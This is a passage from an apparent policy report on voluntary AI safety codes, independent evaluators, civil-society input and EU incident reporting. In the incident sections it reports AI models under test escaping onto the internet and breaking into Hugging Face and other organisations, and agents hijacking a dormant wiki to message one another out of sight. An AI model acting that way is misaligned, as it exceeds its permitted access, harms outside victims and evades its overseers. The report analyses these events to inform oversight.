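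California and Illinois have so far each adopted a different part of a solution. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations obtain official designation as independent verifiers, but it does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law does not create a body to decide who qualifies. A state that combined the two approaches would officially approve auditors and require large developers to hire them.

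Companies would still choose their evaluators, however. Suppose a developer can hire any of three accredited evaluators, and two of them would report that its safeguards are weak. If the developer knows this, it will hire the third and get a favourable report every time. If an independent body picks the evaluator at random, the chance of a critical report is two in three. The chance that it picks the lenient evaluator for three successive models is one in 27.

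Kalkar and colleagues therefore proposed a fund that developers would have to pay into. An administrator outside the developers' control would choose the evaluators and pay them for completed work, whatever they found. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Their examples include the fees that American public companies pay towards the board that oversees their auditors. But those companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so a fund for AI evaluations would go further than the accounting system.

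A fund for external evaluators would be reliable only if developers were required to contribute. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on the company for further funding. Developers could create a similar trust without a law, but they could stop contributing if the evaluations became too critical.

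A regulator could also assign evaluators. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay for the review. In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, for example when the company has provided insufficient information. Having a regulator appoint evaluators prevents companies from choosing their own. But doing this for every release would be slow, and a regulator under political pressure could also choose a lenient evaluator.

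None of these measures would work well if companies could withhold the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues wanted an arbitrator to settle disputes over access. They also wanted evaluators to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company would then gain less by hiding an unfavourable test, because the public would learn that the evaluation was incomplete.

Pooled fees would make little difference to METR's position at Anthropic, because METR doesn't take Anthropic's money but does depend on it for access. A law that required Anthropic to admit some outside evaluator would help, but Anthropic could still replace METR with a more lenient one after a critical report. METR would be more secure if a regulator appointed it and only the regulator could remove it.

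## What civil society can do

METR could question Anthropic's account of its research because Anthropic had given it access that most outsiders never get. Civil society (charities, campaign groups, professional associations and other bodies outside government and business) can still influence a voluntary code by helping to write it and by monitoring whether companies keep it. Bovens would count only the monitoring as accountability, but the drafting matters too, because nobody can later accuse a company of breaking a promise that the drafters left out.

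### Who wrote the EU Code

No EU law sets out how officials should produce a code of practice, as Torchio and Goodger (2025) note in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The Commission therefore designed the process largely as it liked. In September 2024 it appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and draft the text. About 1,000 participants, from AI companies to writers' associations, could comment on three drafts before the final version came out in July 2025.

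The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that develop the models. There were sensible reasons for this. Developers know which tests are practical, and a code that none of them signed would achieve little. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act did not require the Commission to involve civil society, but the Commission did so while giving developers direct access.

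Two groups that investigate corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, took a much harsher view in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* drew on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. Some 350 other organisations could not attend the developers' workshops, and sources said these organisations never received the minutes the organisers had promised. For the general meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or post comments.

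Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. By then, officials were saying that only minor changes were possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19.

Google had complained privately in January that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but they could talk to the people writing the text, while most other participants could only vote on questions.

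Developers also had more leverage than civil society groups. One civil society participant told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the big companies didn't sign, and Meta had already said it wouldn't sign unless the text changed significantly. Civil society groups could only threaten to leave. Reporters Without Borders did leave, but others stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them.

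The lobbying papers are the investigation's best evidence. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, and the third draft made it optional. This shows that the companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but not that their lobbying caused the change, because the chairs gave their own legal reasons for it. The investigation came out before the final text, which partly reversed the change.

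Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the main charge, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). That may be true of written comments, but it is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend.

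Complaints about secrecy grew as the deadline approached. Experts in the working groups reported a distinct lack of transparency from around the third draft, though Torchio and Goodger judged that the Commission had mostly managed an inclusive process well. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claimed that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz is a former Commission director, so the claim deserves attention, but it appeared in an opinion article and is weaker evidence than the lobbying papers.

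### The complaint to the Ombudsman

The Commission also hired consultants to help run the process: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Wavestone had won a "Partner of the Year" award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and the think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and collected questions, but also reviewed or summarised the written comments that went to the drafters. A careless or biased summary could therefore have affected the text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, cautioned that ties to the industry are not automatically a conflict of interest, but he thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared them.

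Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the Commission had not answered the two groups' follow-up questions. In June 2025 the groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision.

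A separate complaint about the EU Code did lead to an inquiry. A member of the European Parliament had noticed that the AI Act requires developers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, while the Code seemed to excuse them from this in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to explain that position, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

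The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and closed it in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An Ombudsman can demand an explanation from the Commission but cannot order it to change a code. If the Commission is right about its own powers, a group that loses an argument while a code is being drafted may have to wait for the next revision.

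### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil society had more success with fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The drafters changed their treatment of risks to these rights several times.

| Version | Treatment of risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination on the required list; most other rights risks in a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" |
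| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moved to the optional category, now for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Companies must consider rights when looking for systemic risks, but rights are not among the four risks that every signatory must examine |

The digital-rights group CDT objected within days of the third draft. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers negative effects on fundamental rights. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's charity 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Their letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also objected that the draft had made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images optional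 concerns.

The signatories of the letter answered the chairs' published explanation of the draft point by point. One of the chairs' reasons was that building on safety frameworks many companies already used would make compliance easy. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse. By the chairs' reasoning, the Code could leave out a subject because companies had neglected it in their own policies.

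The chairs also argued that harm to people's rights arises more clearly in products built on a model, such as a recruitment tool, so the product's maker is better placed to prevent it. The letter's signatories answered that a model's training can itself introduce bias, and that the Act gives the model's developer its own duties.

The hardest disagreement was about the Act's definition of systemic risk, under which a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small, old models can also discriminate, so the chairs had some basis for treating discrimination differently from, say, help with a biological weapon. But the definition also lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and listing them would have little effect if companies could ignore those rights.

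Brando Benifei and several other members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act sided with the critics. They told Virkkunen that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" and asked her to reject the Code if necessary, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

The final text by Samwald and colleagues removed the optional category. Suppose a company finds that its most advanced model marks down job applicants with foreign names. Under the third draft, the company had to examine discrimination only if it judged the risk reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Under the final text, it has to consider discrimination when it lists possible systemic risks, and then analyse the risks it has listed. It may find that older and weaker models do the same thing, conclude that the risk is not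 specific to the most advanced ones, and end its assessment there. The AI Office can challenge that conclusion, but the company doesn't have to set a measurable risk tier for discrimination, though it does for weapons.

The critics therefore secured a requirement that companies look for risks, but no guarantee that companies would act on them. Civil society groups and legislators objected in the same month, so it is impossible to tell which persuaded the drafters. It probably helped that the Parliament's negotiators could explain what they had meant.

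Some participants were fairly satisfied. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, welcomed the recognition of fundamental rights. But they thought the final decisions had leaned heavily on existing corporate practice, and objected that companies could decide for themselves which systemic risks were acceptable. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, called the final code "more balanced" than the drafts but remained concerned that the Commission had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests.

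The final text weakened protection for employees who report dangers. Torchio and Goodger write that it removed whistleblower protection, which is slightly too strong, because Measure 8.3 still mentions an annual reminder of the company's whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliating against people who inform the authorities. But both appear in a list of signs of a healthy risk culture whose items are joined by "and/or", so a company could argue that it need not show all of them.

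### No seat at the Accord

No civil society group signed the Accord, and none is known to have helped write it. Critics such as Tom Wheeler could respond only to a finished document, and the text does not give outsiders a place at the signatories' regular meetings on safety standards. A group worried about discrimination, which the Accord's controls do not cover, would first have to persuade the signatories to revise the Accord.

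The EU Code also mentions a role for civil society after drafting. In its recitals, signatories "recognise" the importance of engaging expert or lay representatives of civil society to understand a model's effects. They don't promise to consult anyone in particular, so a breach would be hard to prove. Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to write formal rules for drafting such codes, including fairer representation of different interests, before the review due by 2027.

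### What outsiders can see

To monitor a signatory, outsiders need information about what it has done. Measure 10.2 of the EU Code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove anything from these summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

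| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Unredacted copy within five business days of approval | Summary if necessary; none if all the company's models are similarly safe or safer models |
| Model Report | Full report | Summary if necessary; none for a similarly safe or safer model |
| Records of key safety decisions | Available on request | No duty to publish |
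| Serious incidents | Reports from the company | No duty to publish |

The company initially decides what is necessary. It could argue that once the AI Office has the full report, a public summary would not reduce any risk. A critic could answer that outside researchers often find flaws a company has missed, and can do so more easily if they know what it has already tested. The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance.

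Asking the AI Office for the full report is unlikely to help. The Code says the office will handle companies' information under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act. Europeans may learn more from the framework a developer must publish in California.

The commercial exception is also broader than the one in the Seoul commitments, because Measure 10.2 does not require companies to weigh the benefit to society.

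### Complaints, tips and lawsuits

Outsiders who suspect a breach can report it to the AI Office, which is able to see the full documents. The office had channels for complaints and for whistleblowers by the time the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Article 89 of the Act gives companies that build products on a model a formal right to complain about its developer. Campaign groups can send the office the same evidence, but that article does not give them a formal right to complain.

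A whistleblower will often have better evidence than a company's published summaries. An employee may know that the company skipped a test or ignored its result, which no summary would reveal. Measure 8.3 offers only weak protection, but it covers anyone who got the information through work for the company, and the EU's whistleblower directive applies separately. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must also help users and other outsiders report serious incidents, including by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

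A lawsuit can force a company to answer in court. Nemitz and Oueslati predicted that American judges might treat a failure to follow the EU Code as evidence of negligence, because the Code shows what reasonable care looks like. If they are right, lawyers could cite the Code even against a company that refused to sign it. European consumers have fewer options, since the Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

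### Which kinds of pressure have worked

Scorecards are the easiest tool to use, but their effect is hard to measure. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute criticised the frameworks of five companies, and all five later improved them. But by then the companies also had new legal duties in California and Europe, so the criticism may have made little difference.

Open letters have a mixed record. The March 2025 letter on fundamental rights, sent to an official who could reject the draft, helped to change the EU Code. British parliamentarians who wrote to accuse Google of breaking the Seoul commitments received only a denial, and nobody had the authority to rule on their accusation.

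Pressure has changed company conduct more clearly in cases that did not involve a safety code. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised within days and released most former employees from the promise. The documents were hard to dispute, and the company depended on the goodwill of its remaining staff.

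A year later OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees, academics and charities had campaigned against the plan and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. OpenAI said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The campaigners supplied the arguments, but OpenAI could not easily ignore the attorneys general, who had legal powers over the nonprofit.

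The most prominent recent attempt was a statement published on 18 November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised it shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

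Another signatory was the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The institute's AI Safety Index had given Anthropic the best grade of any company that July, but that grade was only a C+. The February decision is a matter of record, but whether it makes Anthropic unsafe is a judgement. The signatories, who range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, disagree about what should happen next.

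The statement has not visibly changed Anthropic's policies so far, though less than three weeks have passed. Investors might take it more seriously than the company does, particularly if they expect lawsuits. Unfortunately, it could also discourage openness. Critics were able to quote Anthropic's reasons for abandoning the promise because the company had published them at length, and a more secretive rival might conclude that it is safer to explain nothing. Rules that require every developer to publish the same information would remove the advantage of secrecy.

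### How much companies could safely publish

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Criminals could use it if it were published, and staff may describe a weakness more frankly to the AI Office than in a document that journalists will read.

But much of what the public needs is less sensitive. In the earlier laboratory-planning example, the company could publish the novices' score, its own limit and its safety margin without telling anyone how to make a weapon. Those numbers might help an attacker choose between models, which is a reason to publish them only after the safeguards are in place. The exercise itself and the model's answers should stay confidential.

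Companies could publish the names of their outside evaluators, how many days each had with the model, and whether any objected to its release. The AI Office could list the Model Reports it has received and note which models had no outside testing because the company considered them similarly safe. This information would help campaigners decide where to direct their questions without revealing any dangerous methods.

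### Whether campaigners are qualified to judge

Developers can fairly object that nobody elected the campaign groups. The groups also want different things. The European Writers' Council was mainly concerned about copyright, 5Rights about children, and other groups about models escaping human control. A company that satisfied one might still face criticism from the rest.

However, the groups could only put arguments to the EU Code's drafters and to the Commission, which could reject them. Elected politicians made the same case on fundamental rights. Companies are not elected either, and they have money at stake. They can also afford more staff. A source at a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology companies had more people working on policy than all the civil society organisations combined.

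The objection about expertise is stronger. WITNESS, for instance, praised the final Code for requiring third-party audits of the most capable models. The Code does not require them, and in the same article WITNESS regretted the lack of a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation. Such mistakes are understandable when one or two people have to follow a long technical negotiation, but they make it easier for a company to dismiss a valid complaint. Campaigners could avoid some of these mistakes by working with specialist evaluators, and the AI Office needs enough experts of its own to tell a serious allegation from a misunderstanding.

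Other checks require no technical training. For example, anyone will be able to see on New Year's Day which of the Accord's signatories have announced the roadmaps they promised.

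## Whether codes let regulators act quickly

A regulator may have only days to deal with a dangerous model. A code that is easy to change is of limited use if officials learn about the danger late or can do little once they know, though supporters of codes often count speed among their advantages.

### How quickly the text can change

Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and help with reviews of codes of practice, particularly as technical standards emerge. The next review of the EU Code is due by 2027. The ten commitments in the safety chapter include no procedure for revising it. The Commission would probably have to organise new drafting, more comments and another decision on whether the text is adequate. Signatories would then have to decide whether to accept the new version.

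Nobody seems to have tried this yet. The text of July 2025 appears to be the current one, almost 17 months after its publication.

The first version of the code took ten months to write, and the EU has since amended the Act in less time. The Commission was due to propose the changes on 19 November 2025, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025). The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported that by 20 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had reached an agreement and only had to adopt it formally. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July, a little over eight months after the planned proposal.

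Legislators had an unusual reason to pass the amendment quickly. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, it postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August. The original Act took more than three years. Someone would have to start a revision of one or two measures in the EU Code, but it could well be faster than either the amendment or the original Act.

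The Code can also become stricter without a revision, through guidance from the AI Office or advances in the state of the art. Companies' own frameworks can change even faster. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident. The company must assess whether the framework is good enough and whether it has followed it, and record any lapses.

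The third draft of the Code promised to "facilitate rapid updating". Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI regulation, replied in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* that the drafters should also mention the need for stability, because businesses and families have to plan their investments. She did not oppose all change. She suggested that companies should also consult trade journals and respected news sites, because courts already use these to establish good practice.

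Her distinction is useful because a duty can stay the same while the evidence about how to meet it changes. The final Code mostly works this way, although a company that must keep up with the state of the art cannot know exactly what it will have to do next year. The amendment to the Act is a better example of what worried her. It took effect six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to. If this happens often, companies will learn to put off preparing for new rules.

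### The reporting deadlines

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU Code sets deadlines in days for these reports, depending on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
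| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the company cannot wait until it is certain. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a late report.

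The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, while the analysis of root causes can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code's recitals say that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

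These deadlines are probably the clearest way the Code helps regulators act quickly. A regulator and a company could argue for months about what counts as undue delay, but both can easily tell whether a fixed deadline has passed. The AI Office could also use them as a benchmark for companies that haven't signed the Code.

Other information reaches the AI Office more slowly. A company must send the office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days, provided the company immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risks. A company that released a model on 7 September 2026 could therefore have sent the full report as late as 28 September, after people had used the model for three weeks.

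A company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It must update sooner if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks.

All these deadlines start with a release, a serious incident or a change that the company itself notices. Companies do not have to file a separate report on a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. They must take near misses into account when they review their frameworks and Model Reports, and the AI Office may learn of them that way, but possibly months later.

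### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The timeline below shows how the news came out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | An internal monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach without knowing who was responsible |
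| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it |
| 31 July | Anthropic announces that its models broke into three other organisations during testing |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that reveals the May and June warnings |
| 14 October | The press reports that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |

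Hugging Face had also reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For five days, neither the victim nor the public knew that an AI company was behind it.

Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

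OpenAI did report the hack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If OpenAI reported it before publishing its blog post, the complaint was not quite right about the office, but elected representatives such as Benifei still had to learn of the hack from the company. That would be a problem, because members of the Parliament cannot question the AI Office about an incident they haven't heard of.

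Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published the report's date, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. A cyberattack falls under the five-day deadline. If OpenAI first suspected its models when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had until 21 July to report, the day of its own announcement. If it suspected them earlier, the deadline was earlier.

The deadlines would have done little to prevent the hack. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two internal warnings, the first about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI acknowledged that with hindsight some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But at that stage OpenAI might reasonably have classed the models' behaviour as a near miss, which it would not have had to report separately.

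An employee could have told the AI Office instead. Two employees had already raised concerns about testing with OpenAI's executives, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The law is unclear on whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the hack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, concludes that the Act's reporting duty did not clearly apply.

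But the incident also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) agreed that the incident was reportable but warned that future ones might not be.

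That warning is convincing. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to DW. If the same hack had happened in June, neither model would have been on the market. The case for a legal duty would then have been much weaker, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been just as great.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) noted that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. This happened to OpenAI, which had not intended to run a real-world test.

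The Code covers the incident more clearly than the Act does. Its signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its recitals include development before release in that lifecycle. OpenAI signed the Code in full, so it had promised to report such an incident whether or not the Act required it. However, the Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act, so commitments that go beyond the Act have the least legal backing.

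American state laws would have produced less information. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident the same way. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

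Arnold and Llerena doubted that the hack met all these conditions. They also objected more generally that officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or the risk had grown, but under the laws a company has to report only if it already knows this. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary, whereas reports under the EU Code should cover the chain of events, the causes and the safeguards that failed.

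### What the AI Office didn't hear about

Among other incidents that year, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to message one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts might be true if one refers to a late or informal report, but the public record does not show whether this is the case.

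Independent researchers also revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems in May. RubyGems is an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

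If OpenAI is right about RubyGems, it may have had nothing serious to report. But a company that decides for itself what is serious can keep the regulator from examining that decision. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty rather narrowly, and noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

A short deadline also doesn't help if the company fails to notice the incident. The five days start only when someone there becomes aware of it, and outsiders noticed the wiki first. In September, OpenAI announced a new internal system to speed up its incident reports. The AI Office could help by publishing examples of borderline cases that companies should report, including models that escape from a test without causing known harm.

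### What the AI Office can do

Developers' main duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that for a year the AI Office could only engage with them informally. It therefore depended on their goodwill. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined an invitation, reportedly sent at short notice, to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the risks of its Mythos model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would obtain access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

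Anthropic had signed the EU Code the year before. The Code requires companies to send the AI Office documents and test results, but the Office's power to demand access to the model itself comes from the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over these companies:

- **Information:** it can demand documents and other information under Article 91.
- **Evaluation:** it can test a model and require access to it under Article 92.
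- **Corrective measures:** it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under Article 93.
- **Fines:** it can penalise companies for infringing the Act or failing to cooperate.

The Commission also reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026).

The AI Office first used its mildest power, which is to request information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. On 24 August, the Office sent developers a "Simple request for information", which he thought was less simple than it sounded. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

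In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had first found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It isn't clear whether the requests Virkkunen described were the August ones or later ones.

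By early December the AI Office did not appear to have announced a fine, an order to change a model or a finding that either company had broken the law. That is not necessarily slow, because companies need time to answer and a court could overturn a rushed decision on a disputed exemption. But leading developers release a new model about every two months, so the two companies may have replaced the models in question before the office finishes.

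### How far 36 people can stretch

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune reported that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people to monitor companies. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

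METR's review of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and it covered one subject at one company. If the 36 people in the evaluation unit did nothing else, they could run about 14 reviews of that size at once. That might be enough for one review of each leading developer, but not for several risks at each company. Eleven weeks is also longer than the average gap between models.

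The July amendment to the Act may stretch the AI Office further by giving it sole responsibility for many AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. The European Parliament's summary says the Commission will provide "adequate human, financial and technical resources" for this work, but "adequate" is as hard to measure here as it is in the Code.

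The office therefore has to choose its cases. It could skim every Model Report and send a full team only when a score looks odd, a company has used an exemption several times in a row, or a whistleblower contradicts the report. This would be much harder without the reports, because the office would first have to find out which models existed and what tests each company had run.

### How the United States stopped two models

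The American government acted much faster in June 2026, without any code. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had also placed temporary restrictions on OpenAI and wanted to keep both companies' technology away from American adversaries. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

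The companies signed the Accord more than three months after Anthropic withdrew its models, so the Accord played no part in the withdrawal. The government already had a legal power that it was willing to use. The EU had no comparable power over these models in June. It has one now but does not appear to have used it.

But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a developer's safety tests were good enough. A company that wants to avoid another withdrawal needs to know what to do differently, and a published standard would make that clear. In Bovens's terms, the action had a severe consequence but little of the public explanation and judgement that should come first.

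The June action also concerned access to finished models, whereas the Hugging Face hack came from models under test. There is no public sign that American officials knew about the warnings inside OpenAI, even though they were discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with the company at about the same time. A government can act within days on a danger it knows about, but it can have the power to withdraw a model without knowing what is happening in a developer's test environment.

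### What a code adds to legal power

A code can save a regulator time by settling some questions before an emergency. After the hack, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it had alerted the people affected. The incident reports required by the EU Code should give the AI Office some of these answers without it having to ask. Signatories must also keep incident records for at least five years, so a company cannot easily say it has deleted them.

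The conditions a company lists in its Model Report can similarly help regulators act quickly. If a company had written that its safeguards depended on keeping a model inside its test environment, the model's escape would trigger an update to the report. The AI Office could quote the company's statement when asking why the model was still running, then move to a corrective measure without first arguing about what the company had considered safe.

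Still, the Code did not give the AI Office enough information about the summer's incidents. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered left gaps. A formal request is more likely to fill them because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. It then takes experts, rather than more commitments, to recognise what is missing from the answer.

A new version of the Code could require companies to report near misses, or to report any escape from a test environment within two days. Signatories could agree to this quickly if they wanted to. But if the Act does not cover models that a company is only testing, the Commission could not fine a signatory for breaking the new promise. Legislators and lawyers are already debating whether to change this exemption, but even the unusually fast amendment of 2026 took eight months.
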